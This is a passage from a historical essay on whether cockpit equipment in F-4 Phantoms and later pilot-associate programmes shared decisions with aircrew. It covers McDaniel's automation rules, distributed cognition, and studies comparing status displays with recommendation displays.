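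*The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001) places more of the responsibility on the crews. In its foreword, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion writes that crews themselves gave up long-range shots because they feared hitting other Americans. The two accounts are compatible, since commanders may order what experienced crews already prefer. Either way, a correct firing solution was not enough to permit a shot.

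Higher authorities set other limits. Futrell and colleagues explain that the rules generally protected targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, and that for most of the war crews could not attack MiG bases. The release computer could calculate a bomb's path to a runway even when the pilot had no authority to attack it.

By 1972 a few Air Force Phantoms carried Combat Tree, a device that triggered the identification beacons on North Vietnamese MiGs and so showed which radar contacts were hostile. Crews with Combat Tree could fire at a target they could not see, provided they were certain no friendly aircraft were in front of them.

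On 29 July 1972 a Phantom with this equipment, call sign Cadillac 1, led a flight of four against MiGs north-east of Hanoi. A controller on a Navy ship, call sign Red Crown, directed the flight towards one group. The back-seater followed it with Combat Tree and locked on at about ten miles. Just as the crew reached a firing position, another pilot in the flight radioed that he had been hit. In the confusion, the target moved off the side of the radar screen.

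While searching for it, the back-seater unknowingly locked on to a different group of MiGs, which had come in from the west. The pilot asked Red Crown whether the target was hostile, and Red Crown confirmed that it was. The pilot fired two Sparrows, which destroyed a MiG-21. Neither he nor his back-seater saw it, but two other pilots in the flight saw it destroyed.

This met the three conditions for real consent. The pilot knew that the radar lock did not identify the target, he had time to ask someone who might know, and he could have held his fire. He was still wrong about which aircraft he was attacking, and the answer he got happened to be right for both the old target and the new one.

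At about the same time, another Phantom, Trigger 4, went down nearby. Its two crewmen survived and became prisoners. In the 1990s an Air Force Reserve colonel concluded that Cadillac 1 had very probably shot it down by mistake. The Air Force ordered an investigation, and Harmer and Anderegg's team reconstructed the battle by synchronising five cockpit tape recordings and interviewing surviving aircrew and the Red Crown controller. They found that a MiG had shot down Trigger 4. The film from Cadillac 1's radar screen, which might have shown what its crew saw when they fired, was missing. Hallion writes that the Air Force's present rules for firing beyond visual range came directly from battles like this one.

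## Why the equipment was not seen as sharing decisions

The Air Force investigated Cadillac 1's shot as the act of its two crewmen, although they never saw their target and relied on a radar, an identification device and a voice on the radio. Crews, designers and regulations also treated bomb releases and escapes from missiles as the crew's own acts. The reasons included the machines' limits, the law, engineers' habits and pilots' pride, and these do not all support the same conclusion.

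### Authority on loan

McDaniel states the legal reason clearly in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* (1988). He worked at an Air Force medical research laboratory and offered his rules as a preliminary proposal, so they show how one specialist understood the principle, not what the Air Force required. They also appeared thirty years after the Phantom first flew.

McDaniel starts from Federal Aviation Regulation 91.3(a), which makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and gives him final authority over its operation. McDaniel therefore treats automation in a combat aircraft as delegation, in which the machine has only the authority the pilot gives it. The machine keeps that authority as long as it performs acceptably and the situation allows, but the pilot can withdraw it at will. He remains "ultimately and legally in charge", without exception.

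Weapons are a special case because the pilot's superiors have delegated to him the authority to use lethal force, and McDaniel holds that he cannot pass it on to a machine. One of the 16 rules therefore forbids designers to fully automate the decision to fire. At a minimum, the pilot must give informed consent before an otherwise automatic process can go ahead. Other rules help keep that consent informed by requiring that the pilot be able to find out the state of any function and that the system mark uncertain information as uncertain. The ALR-46 warning receiver would have failed the second requirement, because one of its symbols could mean either a friendly or a hostile fighter.

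The rules on override are stricter. The pilot must be able to override, disable or disconnect any automated function. Any manual override must always be available, and for a critical function he must be able to use it with a single control action. After he overrides a function, it must stay in a safe or neutral state until he takes control.

McDaniel also set out a scale of delegation from 0 to 10. He did not rate the Phantom's equipment, but his definitions allow most of it to be placed on the scale. The autopilot and the Space Shuttle in the table are his own examples.

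| Level | Name | How the machine works with the pilot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Total automation | Needs no monitoring or action, though he can disable it | |
| 9 | Monitored | He can watch, stop and restart it, but not change it | Phantom radar following a locked-on target |
| 8 | Adjustable | He can change its settings while it runs | Autopilot |
| 7 | Optional consent | Announces an action, waits a fixed time, then acts unless he overrides it | |
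| 6 | Consent | Prepares an action and waits indefinitely for his approval | Nearest level to the Phantom's automatic bomb release |
| 5 | Optional path | Lists options and waits for his choice | |
| 4 | Informed | Waits for him to supply data | |
| 3 | Reprogrammable | Runs unless he halts it to modify it | |
| 2 | Operator aiding | Supplies processed information and does nothing else | Phantom warning receivers; the steering dot for missiles |
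| 1 | Operator amplification | Strengthens his own control inputs | Space Shuttle flight control |
| 0 | No automation | He controls the function continuously | Manual bombing |

The bomb release fits level 6 only roughly, because the pilot consented before the computer had determined when to act. The scale has no level for the switch that let the Phantom's computer block a Sparrow launch, but McDaniel describes such arrangements in general terms. The pilot and the machine each have a set sequence of actions, and the function halts if either omits an action.

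Both generations of warning receiver belong at level 2, whether they drew a line for every radar or selected the five emitters the crew would see. The radar's tracking belongs at level 9, although the selection of emitters could change a crew's decision far more than the tracking could. The scale does not reflect this difference because it measures how much the pilot has delegated, and McDaniel deliberately leaves out where the machine's options come from. A list of five choices gets the same level whether artificial intelligence computed it on board, a designer stored it in the program or the pilot entered it before take-off.

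The pilot's final legal authority also does not show that the machine has no share in decisions. Regulation 91.3(a) gives the pilot in command final authority over a co-pilot as well as over an autopilot, yet the two pilots can still share a decision. Final authority rules out an equal partner, but not one with a smaller share.

Final authority can also be hard to use. McDaniel mentions one type of aircraft whose manual backup was so difficult to operate that pilots lost some of the planes while practising with it. The Space Shuttle was inherently unstable, and no pilot could fly it with a manual control system. Four computers ran simultaneously, and the system ignored any computer whose result differed from the other three. The Shuttle's commander was in charge of the vehicle but could not take over this function from the computers. McDaniel accepts that designers sometimes cannot apply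 the rules strictly.

### Dividing the work

Aviation engineers' standard approach was to divide a system into tasks and assign each one to either a person or a machine, a practice called function allocation. This gave them little occasion to ask whether people and machines shared decisions. A description of the profession from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society puts function allocation first among the concerns of engineering psychologists.

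The best-known guide to dividing work between people and machines appeared in the 1951 report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues). Engineers call the guide Fitts's list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once.

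An engineer who divided the escape from an SA-2 in this way would write "receiver" beside detecting the guidance signal, "crew" beside finding the missile and "pilot" beside the turn. A task that two parties carry out by comparing views and settling differences is hard to fit into such a table. McDaniel, in a more detailed version, wants designers to decide who analyses, who proposes, who sets priorities and who consents, in any combination of pilot and machine. When he writes that the two "share the performance of a complex function", he means that each performs some of its parts.

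Over time, engineers' language changed the human's standing more than the machine's. By 1962 Fitts was writing about choosing "components" for a complex system, and argued that the usual question was which one would do an adequate job for less money, weight or power, or with less risk of failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (1984) quotes an Air Force study that called the human operator "a crucial component of the combat aircraft system". In the same magazine's *The Vast Potential of Tactical Technology* (1987), General Skantze discussed how a crew member fits into a weapon system "as a subsystem himself". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise treating people as parts of a work system and trace the practice back at least to Newton, and more specifically to the 1747 treatise *Man a Machine*.

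People's certainty that the pilot decided came from law and military command. It could not have come from the engineers' vocabulary, because calling both pilot and computer "components" gives neither a better claim to the decision. That vocabulary explains only why the engineers seldom examined the certainty.

Despite this vocabulary, engineers did sometimes consider automating decisions. The study that the magazine quoted was the 1982 report of the Air Force Studies Board, a group of outside experts advising the Air Force. Hennessy (1982), in *Report on USAF Studies Board Workshop on Automation in Combat Aircraft*, describes its subject as the "automation of human decision processes" in single-seat fighters and attack aircraft. Its objective was to move "the cognitive content of flying an aircraft and managing its weapons" from the aircrew to an automated system.

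J. C. R. Licklider, who had written in 1960 about people and computers cooperating in decisions, sat on the study's steering committee and its human factors subcommittee. The idea of a machine as a partner was therefore available to the group, but the study's stated objective treats decision-making as work to transfer between person and machine. Thirty-one years after Fitts's list, the group found that engineers had no systematic, widely used method even for dividing the work, and recommended developing one.

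### The man behind the pilot

A Phantom pilot who wanted a second opinion could ask the crewman in the back seat, who could compare turning left with turning right, or object to an attack and explain why. The pilot also heard about some of what the equipment detected from this crewman, and so took it as a colleague's advice. This was especially true in British Phantoms, where only the navigator, in the back seat, had the warning receiver's display.

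Fighter pilots found it hard to share their role even with another man. Laslie and Wetzel, in *#Reviewing Tiger Check*, note that Phantom crews had to learn to work as a team, although tradition celebrated the pilot who fought alone. Hankins, in *#BookReview*, describes disputes over credit for victories. Many men in both seats would have preferred a single-seat fighter, even an older and more vulnerable one. Pilots who were this reluctant to share with a qualified pilot in the back seat were unlikely to see a radar set as sharing their decisions.

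There is mixed evidence for the view that, to the Air Force, help with a hard decision meant another person. The F-105D supports it, because when the service concluded that missile hunting was too much for one man in that aircraft, it added a second. The single-seat F-15, which followed the Phantom as the Air Force's main air-to-air fighter, counts against it. Hankins notes that a computer in the F-15 took over most of the back-seater's tasks. If the back-seater had held a role that a machine might otherwise have filled, pilots should have seen the F-15's computer in that role. Instead, they welcomed the aircraft as a return to flying alone.

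So the second crewman cannot be a general reason why machines were not seen as sharing decisions. He probably only gave every Phantom pilot daily experience of sharing decisions with another person, and a lamp or a dot on a screen did very little by comparison.

### Aces and flying scientists

In his 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Flying knights or Flying scientists?*, Fino looks for part of the answer in how the pilots saw themselves. He had flown and taught in the F-15 for about ten years. In the dissertation and the book he based on it, *Tiger Check* (2017), he follows US Air Force fighter pilots from 1950 to 1980 through three aircraft: the F-86 in Korea, the F-4 in Vietnam and the F-15 in two large exercises in 1977.

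Fino argues that pilots held to a myth that dated from the First World War. In this myth, air fighting was honourable combat between individuals, the pilot's own skill decided it, and the number of aircraft he shot down measured that skill. The myth gave pilots a motive to deny that machines shared their decisions, because if the fire-control computer had helped to decide when to shoot, a pilot's victories would no longer measure only his own skill.

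The F-86 gunsight illustrates the motive. A pilot firing at a crossing target has to aim ahead of it by a distance that depends on the range. Suppose his bullets average 800 metres a second and the target is crossing at 200. At a range of 400 metres, the bullets take half a second to arrive, so he must aim 100 metres ahead. At 600 metres, he must aim 150 metres ahead. If he misjudges 600 metres as 400, his bullets pass 50 metres behind the target. Good pilots had learned to judge the range by eye, but the A-1C(M) gunsight, which reached the F-86 during the Korean War, measured it by radar.

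Many pilots resisted the sight and lobbied for its removal. Veterans of the Second World War were the most reluctant, and their opinions carried weight because they had better combat records. Younger pilots learned how the sight worked and became more lethal with it.

The early sights were also notoriously unreliable, so identity was not the only reason pilots rejected them. Hankins reports that newer versions from mid-1952 worked better and that pilots grew more accepting as a result. The two reviews don't provide enough evidence to tell whether a pilot who rejected the first version was protecting his self-image or had noticed that it often failed. Hankins also thinks Fino tends to assume pilots were hostile to engineers, and would have liked to know how the designers saw their own work.

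Even if pilots clearly had selfish reasons for saying that they alone made the decisions, they could still have been right. Fino's history explains why they would have resisted the idea of a machine sharing in their decisions, even if someone had built one that deserved to.

The myth also adapted. In the F-15, the radar found targets long before the pilot could see them, and the best pilots became those who could combine information from several sensors and get into a firing position first. This gave pilots another way to overlook the machine's part, because what the radar contributed now counted as the skill of the man who worked it. Pilots also influenced the design of the aircraft. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Flying Camelot* summarises a later book by Hankins, which argues that a group of fighter pilots and reformers, active from the 1960s, pressed for aircraft designed around the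 fighter pilot and the dogfight, and that this led to the F-15 and F-16.

### The fear of replacement

Some pilots did imagine a machine making decisions. In 1952 *Life* magazine ran an eight-page illustrated feature predicting that a pilot would soon use his aircraft's "electronic 'brain'" to steer a missile at his enemy. The editors wondered whether the men who flew such aircraft would be "aces" or "flying scientists". Fino, who found the feature during his research, told Laslie and Wetzel that it gave him his organising theme of people coping with technologies that change their work and so threaten their identity.

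Pilots were afraid of becoming button-pushers or losing their place in the cockpit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, some supporters of autonomous missiles were still predicting in 1984 that aircraft would become mere trucks for missiles. Both groups assumed that either the man or the machine would make the decisions. The Air Force Studies Board had made the same assumption, although it hoped for the outcome that pilots feared.

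The Air Force replied to the missile enthusiasts that automation would make the pilot's role larger. Brigadier General Ronald Yates, who managed the F-16 programme, said in the same article that the pilot needed something to show him his targets and threats and to warn him which enemy would kill him if he did nothing. He was asking for a better ranking and a better alert, and a pilot could welcome both without seeing the equipment as sharing his decisions.

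Fino thinks the fear proved mistaken, because the systems that pilots expected to replace them came to depend on skilled pilots. He also rejects the general idea that whatever a machine gains a person must lose. If he is right, the pilots of the 1950s overlooked the possibility of sharing the work with a machine, rather than doing it alone or being replaced. But they had little reason to think of this, because no equipment they knew could have shared the work.

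### Equipment that needed checking

Pilots had also experienced equipment failures. McDaniel writes that accidents caused by bad data had taught them not to trust automated systems, to check them constantly and to resist designs that fully automated critical functions. Digital equipment generally failed less often than older equipment, but its failures tended to be more severe. Some were momentary, so mechanics could not reproduce them on the ground. Hennessy's summary of the 1982 study lists unreliable electronics as a major reason combat aircraft had been unavailable to fly.

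McDaniel estimates that a pilot who continuously watches an automated function can intervene in about one second, whereas a pilot busy with something else needs several, because he first has to notice the failure and diagnose it. If an aircraft is flying automatically at 250 metres a second, 60 metres above flat ground, and a fault tips its path 3 degrees downwards, it will hit the ground in about 4.6 seconds. A pilot who is watching has time to recover, but one who takes five seconds to react does not. The pilot therefore has to watch the machine all the time, so it frees none of his attention for other work.

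Many crews treated their warning sets and bombing computers as evidence to test, as people do with a source they must constantly check. But unreliability is a weak reason for denying that a machine shares a decision, since pilots shared decisions with back-seaters, who also made mistakes. Checking can even bring a person and a machine closer to sharing a decision, because the person compares the machine's assessment of the situation with their own.

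Crews did not always check what the automation was doing. McDaniel describes an L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its whole crew dealt with a faulty bulb in a warning light. He also describes a B-1A bomber crash that killed one crewman and injured another. The pilot moved the wings forward, forgetting that the system for moving fuel to balance the aircraft was in manual mode. The automatic stability system hid the worsening handling until the crew could no longer recover the aircraft. Both crews relied on automation without giving it any part in a deliberate choice.

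Better reliability would have led pilots to delegate more work to the machines rather than share decisions with them. McDaniel advises automating a reliable function more fully and monitoring it less. On his scale, a machine that the pilot comes to trust moves towards level 10, where he does not need to attend to it while it works, so he has fewer occasions to consult it.

### No alternatives and no answers

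The equipment's limits were a better reason. According to Hennessy's summary of the 1982 study, no aircraft had given its pilot effective, accessible aids for assessing alternative strategies. By then the Phantom had been in service for more than twenty years. Its equipment could indicate that a missile site was guiding a missile or that a target was in range, but it could not compare a dive with a turn, or an attack now with an attack after the next aircraft had passed.

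Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), gives a useful test for advisers. Besides offering a solution, an adviser should be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user did something, what side effects would follow, how two actions would interact and how to prevent an unwanted result. Woods was writing about computer consultants in general, and he criticised a hypothetical program that relied on its user to collect data and then offered a solution for the user to accept or reject. He left readers to judge how typical it was, but noted that developers had built some expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, in this way.

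He supported the point with studies of people helping other people. In unsatisfactory meetings between university computer users and human advisers, the adviser asked for certain facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation. The adviser often solved a problem that was close to the user's real one but not the same. In successful meetings, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. So even a human adviser can fail to share a decision if he only delivers answers.

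The back-seater could not use the Phantom's launch light to answer any of Woods's questions. If he doubted it, he could look outside or listen for the radar's rattle, but he could not query the light about what it had detected or whether a turn would help.

Some of the other equipment did have alternatives to compare, though only to a limited extent. The range marks for a Sparrow covered one hypothetical case, a target that turned away. The F-4G's computer went further by ranking radars that the crew could attack.

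But these machines had no way to object to the crew's decisions. Even the F-4G's computer followed the officer's choice when he picked another target. This is a reason not to see any machine in the Phantom as sharing decisions, while the lack of alternatives applies only to most of them.

### The cockpit as the unit that decides

Cognitive scientists have since challenged the division between crew and instruments that all these arguments rely on. They ask what the crew and instruments do together, and suggest that it may be a mistake to look for the one component that decides.

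Hutchins makes the case in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) with a routine task on an MD-80 airliner. As the aircraft slows for landing, the crew must extend the slats and flaps, movable surfaces that let the wing fly safely at lower speeds. The speed for each step depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew use a printed booklet with a card for each weight. The card for about 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the lowest safe manoeuvring speed with both retracted, 177 knots with the slats out and 128 knots for landing with full flaps. The crew post the card where both pilots can see it and slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed indicators.

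The pilots set the speed markers, called bugs, about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have time. During the approach, neither pilot has to recall a number. A pilot watches the needle move towards a marker and extends the next surface. Hutchins argues that the remembering now takes place in a larger system of two people, a card and two instruments, so the markers have not improved the pilot's own memory. He calls the bugs part of "the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds."

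Hollan and Hutchins call this approach distributed cognition. As a general principle, they define the boundary of a cognitive process by the working relations among its elements, whether or not those elements are inside one head. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods had already proposed studying people and machines as one system. In 1985, Woods applied this idea of a joint cognitive system to the alarm and operator that he and Sorkin had treated as one detector. Fino similarly describes fighters as "an inseparable system of humans and machines working together".

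If a cockpit as a whole can be said to remember, perhaps it can also be said to decide. In the escape from a missile, the receiver picked up the guidance signal, the back-seater searched for the missile, and the pilot timed a manoeuvre that came from a drill. If any of these had been missing, the result might have been different. On this account, saying "the pilot decided" gives the last person in a chain credit for all of it.

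The account is right about how the result came about, and the pilot did not act alone. But it does not settle who had authority over the result, because the same information can flow through a cockpit whether or not the computer can overrule the pilot. In the Phantom, the computer could block a shot only when the missile switch was at IN. If the target was in range and the dot was inside the circle, the missile left when the pilot pulled the trigger, whether the switch was at IN or OUT. The radar, the display and the crew exchanged the same information in both cases. The switch position made a difference only when the pilot wanted to fire outside the computer's limits.

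A second difficulty is that Hutchins's system includes a printed card. The card matters because a wrong figure on it could lead the crew to fly too slowly. But it does not compare courses of action or affect the crew's choice by disagreeing. If taking part in the process were enough to share the decision, the card would share it, and so would the grease pencil that crews of some older airliners wrote their speeds with. Woods himself writes that in a joint system the human problem-solver "is in charge" and the machine acts more like a member of his staff.

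Woods also shows why authority cannot be fully separated from how people and machines work together. If a machine offers only a finished answer, its user can only accept or reject that answer. He is still responsible for the outcome, but he may have no good way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Woods warns that some users may always reject the machine's answers, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable, while others may stop using their own judgement because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Phantom crews who switched off their receivers came close to the first habit, and a crew that dived at every launch light without having agreed on that rule beforehand would have been close to the second. In either case the pilot formally keeps his authority but uses little of it.

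### A better machine in the same cockpit

Some objections to saying that the equipment shared decisions depended on its primitive state. It was unreliable, offered no alternatives and could not answer the crew's questions. These objections would not have applied if a Phantom had carried a machine that almost never failed, compared a turn with a dive for the missile actually approaching, and could explain its recommendation to the crew. The Pilot's Associate, a research programme of the 1980s, worked towards an adviser of roughly this kind.

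If a computer shared the pilot's decisions, the back-seater's presence would matter less, and not at all in a single-seat fighter. Engineers might need new words for a task that neither pilot nor machine does alone, but they could find them. Pilots' pride would probably be a greater obstacle than before, because the computer would be doing work that relied on their judgement, whereas a bombing computer had only helped with their aim.

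The legal argument would remain however good the machine's advice became, because McDaniel bases it on the pilot's position. The machine would have only the authority the pilot delegated to it, so it could not be coequal unless legislators or commanders changed the rules. It could still have a smaller share in decisions, as a co-pilot can.

The ban on delegating the use of weapons is harder to classify. McDaniel writes that lethal weapons require human judgement. He could mean that only a person judges such cases well enough, which might stop being true if machines improved. He could also mean that a person must answer for a killing, which would hold however well a machine judged. McDaniel does not separate these two reasons, and in 1988 he had little need to, since both led to the same rule.

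## Recommendations: from the Pilot's Associate to AI advice

In 1984, General Yates asked for something to warn a pilot which enemy would kill him. His request came from a complaint about crowded cockpits. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots often did not know what to do first because they received so much information, and that they did not need "any more sensors or switches".

A warning receiver that ranked threats already did part of this job, but telling the pilot what to do first would require a machine to recommend an action. The same article anticipated computers that would show the pilot when to concentrate on turning away from a missile while other equipment managed the fuel.

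### The Pilot's Associate

In February 1986 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, began building an adviser of this kind, the Pilot's Associate. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) traces the idea to 1978 work by John Reising, later an engineering psychologist at an Air Force laboratory.

The programme also had a political purpose. According to a history by the Good Science Project, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted more money for computing research and thought Congress would pay for military applications more readily than for better computers in general. He offered the Associate, planning software for commanders and a driverless land vehicle. Lockheed built an air-to-air version of the Associate and McDonnell an air-to-ground version. Each was willing to pay half the development costs because it hoped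 the work would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. According to the history, DARPA's awards were $13.2 million and $8.8 million, but Miller and Dorneich value each at about $40 million.

The Associate was a group of expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists. One rule might be that the pilot should release flares if a missile is approaching from behind and the aircraft still has some. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five modules. One assessed what was happening outside the aircraft, and another checked the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan from the pre-flight briefing. The fifth, the pilot interface, connected these modules to the pilot.

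An example with invented numbers shows how these modules might handle a threat. An enemy fighter is 50 kilometres ahead and closing at 500 metres a second, and its missiles can reach 30 kilometres. The situation module combines the sensor reports into one track, identifies the aircraft as hostile and calculates that the pilot will be within range of its missiles in 40 seconds. Meanwhile, the systems module detects a stuck valve, which cuts off 500 of the 3,000 kilograms of fuel on board.

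The tactics planner compares ways to stay clear of the missiles. It rates a wide detour as safest and a descent behind a ridge as next best. The mission planner then calculates that the planned route to the target and home needs 2,200 kilograms of fuel. The detour would raise this to 2,600 and the descent to 2,400. Because of the valve, only 2,500 kilograms can reach the engines, so the interface recommends the descent.

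The pilot might see only an instruction to descend behind the ridge. That instruction depends on an identification, a missile range and a fuel estimate, any of which could be wrong. He may also have a good reason to prefer the detour, such as being willing to give up the target and go home early. An alert about the fighter would have left these trade-offs to him. They are already built into the recommendation, and he can question them only if the interface shows them to him.

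### What the Associate could do

Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The software identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes. At that speed, advice that should have taken ten seconds would have taken a minute, and an enemy fighter could already have fired.

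The programme's managers were not worried, because they expected much faster computers by about 1990. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data. The Air Force hoped to have the Associate in aircraft within a few years, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen.

Slow computers were one obstacle, and conflicting advice was another. Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got advice from one that contradicted another. In the example, the tactics planner would recommend the detour and the mission planner would recommend against it. Lockheed's engineers developed a structure called a plan and goal graph, which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and give him consistent advice.

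The software also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict accurately where they would leave the two aircraft. This was a serious weakness in a tactical adviser, because comparing a left turn with a right turn means predicting where the enemy will be after each. In a conclusion quoted by the Good Science Project, Banks and Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager for the Associate, reported that it had needed methods for reasoning about uncertainty and modelling pilots that nobody had yet developed. Engineers also lacked techniques for verifying such a system, so even a version that worked in demonstrations would have been hard to approve for combat.

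DARPA's planning software for the US Navy did better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, developers fed it the same data the headquarters received, and experienced officers tried it and told the developers what to improve. By 1987 it had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The officers worked in a quiet room, where speech-recognition software could handle almost 5,000 words, compared with about 50 commands for a noisy fighter cockpit. They also had time to question a plan before anyone acted on it.

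### A subordinate by design

According to Miller and Dorneich, the programme's engineers chose the word "associate" to distinguish the system from a drone, an assistant or a coach. An associate would be highly competent and could start tasks on its own, or even interrupt the pilot, but it would always serve his goals. A 1994 definition they quote describes it as "subordinate but semi-autonomous". Wherever feasible, the pilot would authorise its actions, either just before they happened (consent) or on the ground before the mission (delegation).

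A subordinate can still share in a decision, as a co-pilot does. The Associate met one of the conditions for sharing more fully than any equipment in the Phantom, because it compared several courses of action for the current situation and considered the rest of the mission. It also came closer to having a say, because it could interrupt the pilot to object to what he was doing, but nothing in the design obliged him to consider the objection. In some later associates, the pilot could in effect tell the software that he did not intend to attack and that it should stop trying to help him do so, whereas a human co-pilot who got that answer could ask why.

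Miller and Dorneich argue for keeping the pilot in charge because he is responsible for his aircraft, as McDaniel had also stressed, and because operators were often unwilling to use associates in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. Miller had worked on such systems for 17 years, but the two present these lessons as opinions, not measured results. They also count Microsoft's "infamous" animated paper clip as the most widely deployed associate. It interrupted office workers with help they had not asked for, and many found this irritating even though they were only writing letters.

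### The human-electronic crew

In April 1987 US Air Force representatives gave a paper in London and Swansea that discussed sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember". Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether the two could be called a team, and why anyone needed a pilot at all. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, describe the workshops that followed in 1988, 1990 and 1994. Each workshop's title was a question, first about whether the human and electronic crew could work together, then whether the team was maturing, and finally whether it could be trusted.

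At the 1994 workshop in Cambridge, aircrew said they would accept an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. According to the proceedings, they wanted advice but did not want the machine to second-guess or overrule them. The computer could compare the options but would have no say in the choice. When researchers called the pilot and the computer a team, they were describing how closely the two would work together, and the aircrew had already settled that the pilot would have the final say.

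Group Captain G. A. Miller, who gave the opening address for the British Ministry of Defence, wanted future aircraft systems to "share the intellectual workload". He also insisted that a human command the aircraft, because computers could not match human ingenuity in unexpected situations. He had commanded a squadron of Tornados, two-seat strike aircraft with a radar that could guide them automatically over hills. He was happy to let crews use this system at low level in bad weather because the pilot could monitor and override it. He trusted the electronics only in combination with the crew.

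The group captain also doubted that better machines would get more freedom to act. Commanders sometimes required pilots to identify a target by eye because they did not trust the sensors. But such rules were also the politicians' last means of controlling events on the battlefield, so he expected trustworthy systems to increase confidence of success without changing the rules much. Political control is therefore a separate reason to withhold authority from a machine, however good it is.

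The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) predicted a larger change, in which people and machines would have to make decisions together and the crew's contribution would be only one of many inputs to the aircraft's computers. German designers took a middle course with a crew assistant for military transport aircraft. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* (2000) calls for a kind of "electronic crewmember" that guides the crew's attention to the "objectively most urgent task", much as Yates had wanted. The assistant's designers had stressed at Cambridge that it would make no decisions of its own.

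### An associate for helicopter crews

The US Army developed the idea further in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million programme for a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) reports on tests in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. This Miller is Christopher Miller, then at Honeywell, not the group captain.

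The tests compared two versions of a cockpit with advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, one with the associate and one without. The associate kept a list of the tasks the crew were doing, partly by inferring them from the pilots' actions, and rearranged the displays to suit those tasks. If an unexpected enemy appeared, it removed navigation symbols from the map, added threat symbols and zoomed in.

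Eight pilots in four crews trained for about 25 hours each. Every crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions, half of them with the associate. The pilots rated its four display functions from 1 to 5, and three reached the average of 3.5 that the researchers had set as satisfactory. The pilots reported that the associate "frequently" gave them the right information at the right time and that they had to correct it only occasionally. Their average workload score on a standard questionnaire fell from 57 to 46, but their ratings of their own performance did not change significantly.

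The software sometimes misjudged a crew's intentions. When the pilots met an enemy and meant to respond, it "frequently" recognised this (4.15 out of 5). When they meant to fly on past, its rating for wrongly treating them as responding was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". Four small lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed the phase of the mission and the task that the software rated most important for each pilot and for itself, so the pilots could see a mistake and press the buttons to correct it. They found this simple display of considerable use.

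All eight helicopter pilots left every display function on throughout their full missions, although they were free to turn any off. Some Phantom crews, by contrast, had turned off their warning receivers. The helicopter crews found their machine almost always predictable, and they could correct one mistaken guess without losing the rest of its help. They were also flying in a simulator, where a distraction could not kill them.

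Eight people's opinions are limited evidence, and the researchers were still analysing the measurements of how well the crews performed. The simulation also left out the function that would have transferred tasks between the pilots and the machine. The pilots mostly rated the choice and arrangement of information, which is ranking, so their approval is little evidence of how they would treat a recommendation.

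The helicopter's equipment could recommend a position to attack from and show how that position scored on nine of the Army's standard criteria. The scores gave the crew reasons they could question, which the Phantom's equipment never did. But the window showing them was so large that it could cover the enemy's symbols on the map, so the associate had to place it elsewhere.

The Army later tested the associate in a modified Apache helicopter, in more than 90 flights according to Miller and Dorneich.

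### Stating a condition or naming an action

Pilots may like a computer adviser and still make mistakes by following its advice. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, who worked on flight planning, point out that the knowledge in a problem-solving program is likely to be incomplete for any complex real task, so its advice may usually be good but fail badly in a case its programmers did not foresee. Designers can limit the damage by having the machine report a condition and leave the choice of action to the person.

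Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two approaches in *Status or Recommendation*. Volunteers in a simulated air-defence task had to identify aircraft with the help of an automated aid. The aid gave one group information about an aircraft's status, another a recommendation, and a third both. All three groups did better than people without an aid. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered least in the group that had only status information.

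Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for roughly opposite responses. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but must pull back to recover from a tail stall, so a wrong diagnosis can lead him to make things worse.

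Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a display that showed what action to take. Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than the pilots with no aid, especially when the display showed an action. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be preferable unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

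With a status display, the pilot must still work out what to do, and while doing so he may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies. A command lets him act immediately, which saves time if the command is right. Which display is better therefore depends on how often the aid is right, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose pilots choose the right action 80% of the time without an aid. A correct recommendation raises that rate to 98%, while a wrong one lowers it to 20%. Correct status information raises it to 95%, and wrong information lowers it to 50%.

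| How often the aid is right | Right actions, no aid | Right actions, status display | Right actions, recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
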